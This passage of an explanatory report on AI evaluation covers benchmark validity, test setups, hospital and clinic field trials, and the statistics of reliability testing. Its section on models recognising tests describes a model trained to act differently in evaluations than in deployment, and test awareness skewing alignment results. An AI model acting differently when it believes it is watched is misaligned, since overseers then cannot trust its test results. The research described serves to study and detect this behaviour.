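3. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score, compute it for many models, and see whether it correlates with the other abilities as predicted.
4. If it doesn't, they revise the benchmarks or the theory.

The last step is difficult because a mismatch doesn't show whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong. Some studies have found language models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The reasoning test may be poor, or reasoning may work differently in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, since benchmark design is the less mature science. He accepts that a theory of human abilities may need changes for language models, but prefers to start with that theory because users will understand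 "reasoning" in the human sense.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a large check of this kind, though without a theory of how the abilities should relate. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, and ranked the models on each of the rest. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, and their rankings should be more alike than those from benchmarks that measure different things.

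Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. The scores therefore hardly support a supplier's claim that its model is better at reasoning than at knowledge. One explanation is that a single general ability accounts for most of the results. Desai and colleagues didn't correct for that, so a finer analysis might still distinguish the two abilities.

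Safety benchmarks were less consistent. Rankings on different tests of bias, or on different tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often had little relation to each other and sometimes ran in opposite directions. A buyer therefore can't assume that rankings will be as stable elsewhere as they were for image classifiers. "Bias" may cover several separate things, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the safety tests are badly made, but a buyer who wants "the least biased model" will get different answers from different tests.

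Models' rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias test, were more like their rankings on a reasoning test than on other bias tests. In a typical item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. The scoring method also mattered, since benchmarks that use another language model to grade free-form answers tended to give similar results even when they were supposed to measure different things.

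With a complete network, the hospital would know what "reasoning" means, but not whether reasoning scores predict good discharge summaries. Freiesleben's account includes a separate check for this. Someone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score has to verify that the score correlates with skill at tax forms, and the only way to do that is to test some models on tax forms.

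### The setup is part of what a score measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but only with a special test setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes a score of 70.3% with the standard setup.

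*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference using the previous version of the model. The standard setup connects every company's models to the games through the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning the testers asked for, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one. Its best score with the adapted setup also cost less to achieve than its best with the standard setup.

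So changing the setup added 37 points for the older version and about 30 for the newer one, while moving from the older version to the newer one with the standard setup added fewer than eight. The setup can also affect which model seems best. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so a comparison using that setup would rank it above the model with the perfect score.

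OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the company's engineers stopped the test software from discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest part of the record. OpenAI urged evaluators to use settings that match real use. The company benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone who will use the model with those settings.

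ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. One shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A hospital also needs to know how well the model works in the software on its own wards. If that software sends the notes in pieces and discards the model's reasoning after each piece, a score from the adapted setup may greatly overstate how well the model will do there.

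A score should therefore come with a description of the system that was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides that description into the system's identity and its operational context, which includes the tools it could use and the limits on computing. The hospital can compare each item with the "exact system" field of its purpose statement. If they differ, it should treat the score as evidence about a related system.

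### Paid projects as test items

Some benchmarks address a buyer's question much more directly than exams or games do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and measured the share on which the agent's result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. A year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

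This design leaves much less doubt about whether the test captures the task. The items are work that people wanted, and success requires a finished product that meets a professional standard. The test also evaluates an agent that has to complete a project, which is closer to a deployed system than a model that picks answers from a list.

Even so, a buyer can't tell from the score alone whether the agent is adequate. Suppose a small publisher pays freelancers $200 for each book cover and is considering using an agent instead. The index averages over many kinds of projects, so the agent's success rate on covers could be far above or below 41%. If the rate on covers were 41%, the agent would be inadequate for getting a professional cover at the first attempt, because it would fail more often than not.

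The same agent could be adequate for a different goal. Suppose an attempt costs $5, and an editor spends $20 worth of time judging the result. The publisher keeps the good covers and orders the rest from a freelancer for $200 each. With 59% of attempts failing, the average cost per cover is $25 plus 59% of $200, or about $143, compared with $200 for using the freelancer every time. This works only if the editor can tell a good cover from a bad one, which the index doesn't measure. If the work were accounting, and a mistake was discovered only when the tax office wrote a year later, the same 41% success rate would be useless.

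The index also compares every result with a professional's, but a buyer may need less (a poster for a school play) or more (a brochure with safety instructions). It measures what an agent produces, and learning how well people perform when they work with one requires a different kind of study. A buyer can remove most of these differences by keeping the index's design and changing its contents. To test an agent for its own purpose, the publisher could collect its last hundred cover briefs, run the agent it means to use on them, and have its own editors judge the results without knowing who made them.

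### When to use a benchmark

| | Benchmark testing | Purpose-relative validation |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How well does this model do on these items, and how does it compare with others? | Are these users very likely to reach this goal with this system? |
| Sample | Fixed items that the benchmark's makers chose, often for convenience | Cases from the uses that the purpose statement covers |
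| Unit tested | Usually a model in the evaluator's setup | The exact system, with its users and their checks where the claim depends on them |
| What a pass licenses | A claim about similar items, and often a ranking; more only with further evidence | Use for the stated purpose, in the stated context, while the statement remains valid |
| Cost | Low for each buyer, since one run serves everyone | High, since each buyer needs its own cases and people who can judge them |

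Running a benchmark takes far less work than having doctors check a system's output. Desai and colleagues needed roughly 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip to collect their results for all 53 models, and they published the data for anyone to use. A doctor who takes ten minutes to check a draft needs more than 330 hours to check 2,000 of them, and the results apply to only one system in one hospital. It therefore makes sense to use benchmarks wherever they are sufficient.

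Benchmark scores are often adequate for ranking models. A hospital that cannot test thirty models on its own notes can use benchmarks to choose three to test, provided it ignores small differences in score and prefers benchmarks that resemble its task. If a benchmark ranked the models badly, the hospital would lose some time or miss a good candidate, but no patient would get a wrong letter because of it.

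Benchmarks also suit researchers and governments that want to track progress. On ARC-AGI-3's official setup, OpenAI's models went from 0.4% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. Each model played the same games through the same interface, so the scores are good evidence of rapid improvement at this kind of game. A benchmark stops being useful for tracking progress when scores approach the maximum. Programs now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, an early benchmark, with about 99.87% accuracy, so MNIST scores can hardly distinguish one good method from another.

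A benchmark can also screen out unsuitable models. Failing a test of something that every safe discharge summary requires is good evidence that a model won't write safe summaries, even though passing an exam is poor evidence that it will. The hospital could write fifty short questions about pairs of drugs with similar names and reject any model that mixes them up. It should first check that the setup isn't causing the errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol looked far worse at games when the software kept erasing its reasoning. If a model still confuses the drugs in the software the wards will use, the hospital can reject it without using the 330 hours of its doctors' time.

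## Testing the system in its conditions of use

Benchmarks can help the hospital cut thirty models down to three. But it needs evidence about the whole system, as its own doctors would use it, to learn whether any of the three would draft discharge summaries well enough on its wards. Parker describes four kinds of evidence that a tool is adequate for a purpose: facts about its construction, the performance of its components, direct tests and indirect tests. An evaluator has to weigh whichever of these are available.

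### Construction and components

Sometimes a system's design is enough to show that it is inadequate for a purpose. In one of Parker's examples, a climate model treats the ocean as a slab with no internal currents, so it can't show how currents will change as the climate warms, and nobody needs to run it to know this. The hospital can look for similar mismatches. If a system reads only the last twenty pages of notes and a stay produces forty, it will miss a penicillin allergy that a nurse recorded on the first day. This check costs almost nothing, and the hospital can make it before buying anything, provided the supplier describes the system honestly.

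Evidence about a system's design is more useful for ruling the system out than for supporting its use. If a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with people, that is some reason to expect it to be useful for testing a drug, because biologists understand what the pathways do. Nobody understands language models well enough to draw a similar conclusion from, say, the number of medical textbooks in the training data.

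A system with a more capable model can also be less useful in practice. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has an assistant that checks clinicians' decisions during visits. Penda preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model that is better at hard medical questions, because clinicians need the advice before they act.

Component tests check each part of the system separately. In some fields, engineers set a requirement for each part in advance, for example that its output stay within 5% of the observed values. The hospital can test whether the search tool finds every note about allergies, whether the model copies doses correctly, and whether doctors catch errors that a colleague has planted in sample drafts. These tests help explain why drafts go wrong, but they can also mislead, because one part's errors may not matter in the whole system, and parts that work well separately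 may work badly together.

### Medical chatbots and their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial showing that parts that work well separately can work badly together. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. In 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to work through the scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or with whatever they would normally use at home.

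Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, but only about a third of their suggestions were right, and users were poor at identifying the right ones. Wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one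 was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Testing the models alone had left out the user, and Bean and colleagues also tried two common substitutes for real users, exam questions and simulated patients. Neither predicted the failures. The models' accuracy on exam questions about the same conditions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

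These models are now old, and the participants weren't ill, so 34.5% is a poor guide to how patients would do with a current chatbot. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would too. Later work gives some reason to keep checking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that benchmark cases are already well described, whereas patients may be vague or play down a serious symptom. It also cites tests in which public chatbots still gave unsafe answers to patients' questions.

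An artificial test can also distort the result in other ways. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the format of the test accounts for part of the apparent failure of consumer health AI at triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care.

### Direct and indirect tests

A direct test checks a tool on a sample of the uses that the claim is about. To test a model that predicts a wind farm's output, someone can use it as the farm's operators will and count how often its predictions are close enough. Parker notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether the cases are typical or unusually easy or hard.

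In an indirect test, scientists try a model on cases other than those it is meant for. For example, they may test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor on other materials in other places, rather than wait for a leak. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor.

Most tests that a supplier can run before a sale give the buyer only indirect evidence of how the system will work in use. Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, suggest asking how closely the test situation resembles the real one and how closely the measure reflects what people need. They take three levels of testing from research on explaining AI decisions. In the most realistic tests, people do their real task with the real application. At the next level,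 people do a simplified task, and the cheapest tests use a formula instead of people.

Automated tests of computer code take relatively little effort to run. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests determine whether it passes. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examines how often the projects' maintainers would have accepted the patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written them.

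Maintainers sometimes disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR had them review 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than in the corrected maintainer reviews.

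Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to people who work with the code later. Others didn't fix the problem, or broke something else in the program.

The benchmark had left out part of the methodology, the review that a patch normally goes through before anyone uses it. METR added the review but gave each model only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch in response to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result doesn't justify subtracting 24 points from a current model's score.

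Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that such tests were often written to check one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works. When the maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for one of the problems.

### Field trials in Nairobi

Penda's assistant, AI Consult, had a much more direct test. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal, but they make the final decision.

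In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of them. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. (OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

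The first month had gone less well. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, which Penda discovered only by watching them at work. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Clinicians were also ignoring many red alerts. Penda could tell by comparing them with a group for whom the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. At first, about 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After Penda fixed the software and started coaching clinicians, the rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other.

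During that first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only about 4%, compared with 13% later. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. But a benchmark of the model's medical knowledge couldn't have detected any of these problems, because they came from a busy network, alerts that interrupted people, and clinicians who hadn't yet learned when to act on them.

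A larger question is whether fewer errors in the records meant healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of the tool at 16 Penda clinics later in 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool but was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

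There is therefore good evidence that the tool improves treatment plans, but no convincing evidence yet that it prevents treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues found that failures were rarer than they expected, and detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. They also say it is an open question which outcome to use when judging a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care. The hospital's task is easier because its stated purpose concerns the letters, but it shouldn't claim that good letters have made its patients healthier.

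### When a model recognises a test

A language model, unlike a storm surge model, may behave differently when its input contains signs that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code in evaluations but not in deployment. An evaluator who looked only at tests would wrongly conclude that the model always adds type hints. Even a test built from realistic cases may therefore fail to show how a model behaves in real use.

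Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked questions such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. Depending on the model, the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation was 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The real conversations came mostly from public collections, which may differ from any company's traffic.

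A model that can recognise a test when asked may not raise the subject unprompted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints about people's preferences, 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. They probably recognised it more often than that, since a model can do so without writing it down.

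The effect on behaviour is less clear. OpenAI reports that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A high recognition score therefore doesn't show that a model's test results are wrong, but evaluators need some other reason to think they are right.

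*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside group declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

Testers can also be wrong about the circumstances of a test. Suppose they tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup has connected it to the internet. Anything the model does to other computers is then real, so they are not running the test they intended.

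A model seems less likely to behave differently in a test when it is drafting discharge summaries than when it is being tested for honesty or willingness to do harm. The hospital can still reduce this risk with little effort by testing the model on real notes in the software the wards will use, instead of on tidy notes about invented patients with names like "Test Patient 4".

### Replaying real conversations

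OpenAI has tried a similar approach on a much larger scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, after software had removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, used these counts to forecast the new model's behaviour, and compared the forecasts with how often the misbehaviour occurred after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

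On replayed conversations, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in ordinary use, and far more rarely than in traditional evaluations. The rates forecast from replay were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. In 13 cases where a rate changed substantially and a comparison was possible, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 7 times.

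The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall, partly because many rates had stayed about the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, not to changes in what users were asking. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

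Replay suits discharge summaries, since a draft is one reply to a set of notes that already exists. Replay is less suited to a system that acts on the world, because the system's tools have to respond as they would have at the time. Replay also stops at the model's reply, so it couldn't have revealed that Penda's clinicians were ignoring alerts.

### Weighing the evidence

Parker finds that scientists often don't explain how their evidence shows that a model is adequate. The team that modelled the Rhine delta, for example, asked a series of questions about their model's design and performance, answered yes to all of them, and concluded that the model was adequate without saying why those questions were enough.

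This step has no accepted formula, but the trials suggest some rules for the hospital. Averaging is a bad idea because the mean of 94.9% for the chatbots alone and 34.5% for their users would not describe how either performed. If two tests disagree about the same claim, the one closer to the conditions of use should normally count for more, provided it was large enough and well run.

Agreement between tests is also weaker evidence when the tests leave out the same thing. Suppose a medical chatbot does well on exam questions and with simulated patients. Neither test includes a real person who forgets to mention a symptom, so the second result adds less confidence than an independent test would. A design review, a check of the search tool's accuracy and a trial on the wards are more likely to have different weaknesses.

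The hospital should also decide in advance which results would make it stop. Otherwise, after months of work, it will be tempted to dismiss a bad week on a night ward as one tired doctor's fault, even though tired doctors are part of the conditions in which the system will be used.

### An order of tests for the discharge summaries

It makes sense to begin with tests that are cheap and put no patient at risk, and to let doctors send out letters based on the drafts only after the system has passed them:

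1. **Read the design.** The hospital checks that the system can open every relevant record and take in the longest set of notes, and that the supplier will fix the version. A failure here may rule the system out in an afternoon.
2. **Test the parts.** Staff try the search tool and the model on awkward cases, such as a drug that a doctor stopped and later restarted. They also give doctors sample drafts with planted errors, to see how many they catch.
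3. **Replay past stays.** The system drafts letters for patients who have already gone home. Staff must first remove the signed letter and everything written after it, or the system could simply copy the answer. Other doctors then compare the drafts with the notes.
4. **Run in shadow mode.** The system drafts letters from live notes on every ward that the purpose statement covers, day and night, but the ward doctors don't see them. Running all the wards at once should reveal the kind of slowdown that Penda found late. It also shows what happens when a blood result is still missing at the moment of discharge.
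5. **Start on two wards.** Doctors use the drafts for real letters, and a second doctor checks each letter before it goes out. The hospital measures how long the first doctor takes, which notes they open and which errors they miss.
6. **Extend the use.** The hospital adds wards gradually and replaces the second check with checks on a random sample of letters. To learn whether the system improves on the old way of working, it can randomly choose which doctors get access first.

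The limit on serious errors applies to drafts before review, so replay tests that part of the claim almost directly. Replay provides almost no evidence about whether doctors can check and sign 90% of drafts within ten minutes, which the hospital can first test directly in the fifth step. Even in that step, the second doctor changes the circumstances, because the first may read less carefully knowing that somebody else will check the draft. The hospital therefore has reason to keep measuring after the second check ends.

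If the error rate jumps between replay and shadow mode, the old notes probably differed from the live ones, or the test software differed from the software on the wards. The hospital should find out which before going on. When it fixes a problem, it should return to the earliest step that the fix could affect. A clearer button may need only another week on the two wards, but new instructions for the model require replaying the past stays again.

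## How many tests are needed, and of which uses

Before the hospital replays any past stays, it has to decide how many drafts its doctors will check. Its limit is a serious error in at most 1 in 1,000 drafts. 1,000 drafts without a serious error would not be enough to show that the system meets this limit, because a system that makes serious errors at exactly that rate would still produce 1,000 drafts without one 37% of the time.

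### Counting clean drafts

Call the true rate of serious errors p, and suppose that an error in one draft makes an error in the next no more or less likely. Each draft is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n drafts in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The hospital wants a system whose error rate is p or worse to have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

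Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of drafts:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the hospital needs 2,995 clean drafts, or roughly 3 divided by p. At ten minutes a draft, that takes about 500 hours of doctors' time.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. It means that a system whose rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a system that has passed is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

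If the hospital is willing to accept one serious error in the sample, it needs about 4,740 drafts, because the chances of no errors and of exactly one now have to add up to at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The tester has to choose in advance between a test of 2,995 drafts that allows no errors and a test of 4,740 that allows one. If the tester plans for 2,995, finds one error and then continues to 4,740, a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

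A short test will also fail many good systems. A system that makes a serious error in 1 in 2,000 drafts has half the error rate the hospital allows, but only a 22% chance of producing 2,995 clean drafts. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would have to check about 19,000 drafts, nearly a year's worth, and allow up to 12 with serious errors. The shortest test therefore makes sense only if the hospital expects the system's error rate to be far below the limit.

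The purpose statement also applies the limit separately to each named group. Patients who spoke to staff through an interpreter make up 5% of the total, so a random sample of 2,995 drafts would include only about 150 of theirs. If those are all error-free, the hospital can be confident only that the group's error rate is below 2%, twenty times the limit. To support the claim for this group, it needs 2,995 of their drafts, or about three years of records.

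Even a system that meets the limit can fail often if enough people use it. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.1% and a million uses a day could fail 1,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day, its developer would need almost 3 million tests without a failure. The tests are fairly easy to run because thousands of copies of a chatbot can work at once, but if a person takes ten minutes to judge each answer, judging them all takes about 500,000 hours.

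### Reliability that testing can't show

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. An often quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have a probability of about 0.1 of such a failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could ever show that software was this reliable.

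They assumed that failures come at random at a constant rate, and that the observer has no prior opinion about that rate. If the software has already run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, engineers would first have to watch the software run that long, about 114,000 years, without a failure. To reach the same confidence after much less testing, they must already have good grounds for believing that the software is extremely reliable.

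Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for one command and control system, total test time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so if the hospital changes the model's instructions after finding an error, it should restart its count of 2,995 drafts from zero.

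A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next model. If the last n products of a method all met the requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last five models were safe, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This is probably too high, because the formula treats the products as independent trials of the same method, and a new AI model may differ from the last in ways that matter.

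One solution is to rely less on the software. Under UK nuclear industry guidelines at the time, engineers could not assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they added separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is a lot but not impossible. The hospital's rule that a doctor checks every draft serves the same purpose as those separate mechanisms.

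The 1993 argument depends on how little a record without failures can show, so it applies to today's models too. Later standards accept the argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

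### The share of each kind of use

The hospital's system does one job, but the ministry's chatbot does many, and its overall failure rate depends on how often each comes up. An operational profile lists the kinds of use and the share of all uses that each makes up. If kind i has share sᵢ and failure rate rᵢ, and there are k kinds, the overall failure rate is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s_k r_k

Suppose staff mostly ask the chatbot to rewrite text, but start asking more legal questions after a new law comes into force:

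| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share before | Adds to overall rate | Share after | Adds to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Questions about ministry policy | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Legal questions | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 10% | 2.00% |
| All requests | | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 2.18% |

The model is unchanged, but its overall failure rate is nearly six times as high. Even a rise in legal questions from 1% to 3%, with an equal fall in rewriting, would double the original rate. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a software product's reliability is really its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another.

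An assessor who knows the profile can also divide her tests more sensibly. A random sample of 3,000 requests from before the new law would contain about 30 legal questions, although these cause more than half of the failures. If 6 of the 30 failed, the true failure rate on legal questions could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. If she tested 300 and 60 failed, the range would narrow to between 16% and 25%. So she should test more legal questions than their share suggests, and then weight each kind's failure rate by its share. If the shares change later, she can recalculate the overall rate without running new tests, as long as the requests within each kind stay much the same. (With a failure rate of 20%, the ministry may prefer to exclude legal questions altogether.)

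### What published usage studies offer

The ministry's own logs are the best source for its profile. If it has no logs yet, it can start with the usage studies that AI developers publish. These studies also show how quickly a profile can change.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all use. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, from May 2024 to June 2025. Over a year, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use, seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and practical guidance stayed at around 29%.

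OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but leaves out accounts managed by organisations, which are the most like the ministry's. A new product can change what people ask for. *From asking to doing* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that requests involving images and other media have risen to 7.8% of messages since the company released a new image model in April, and make up more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. Individual users also try more kinds of task over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried, counted in 53 categories. A profile from the ministry's first month would therefore probably be too narrow.

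Profiles also change within a week. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more medical questions and wanted more investment advice. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each covered seven days, and a sample from one week in May would have missed this rise in tax questions. Use is also becoming less concentrated. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of use in the three months to February 2026.

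These studies mostly sort requests by topic, not by how likely the model is to fail. A category for specific information could include questions about both a film's release date and the deadline for an asylum appeal. Requests can also get harder without changing category. According to The Next Web, requests to OpenAI's coding agent for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, but a profile by topic would still count them all as programming.

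The automatic sorting can also go wrong, and small errors matter most for rare kinds of request. If 1% of the ministry's requests are legal questions, and a classifier wrongly labels 1% of the others as legal, legal questions will appear about twice as common as they are.

### Kinds of use nobody has seen yet

A profile can include only the kinds of use that have already come up. But an assessor can estimate how much it leaves out, using a method that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The quantity they wanted, which *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) defines formally, is the combined share of all the kinds that haven't appeared in the sample. That is also the chance that the next use will be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

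f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of uses in the sample. If the assessor sorts 10,000 requests and finds 300 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 3%.

This works because any request in the sample can be removed and treated as the next to arrive. It would be of a new kind only if its kind appeared exactly once in the sample, which is true of 300 of the 10,000 requests.

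Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A "kind" was the path an input took through the code, together with whether the software crashed. In a test of a library that many browsers use to read images, the fuzzer had found 447 paths exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day it was below 1 in a million. Because nothing had crashed, a crash would have counted as a new kind, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

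The assessor could use the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the chatbot's failure rate, but her sample of 10,000 requests gives her a better method. If all of them had succeeded, the formula for clean tests would put the failure rate below about 0.03%. That figure already allows for rare kinds of request, because they had a fair chance of appearing in the sample.

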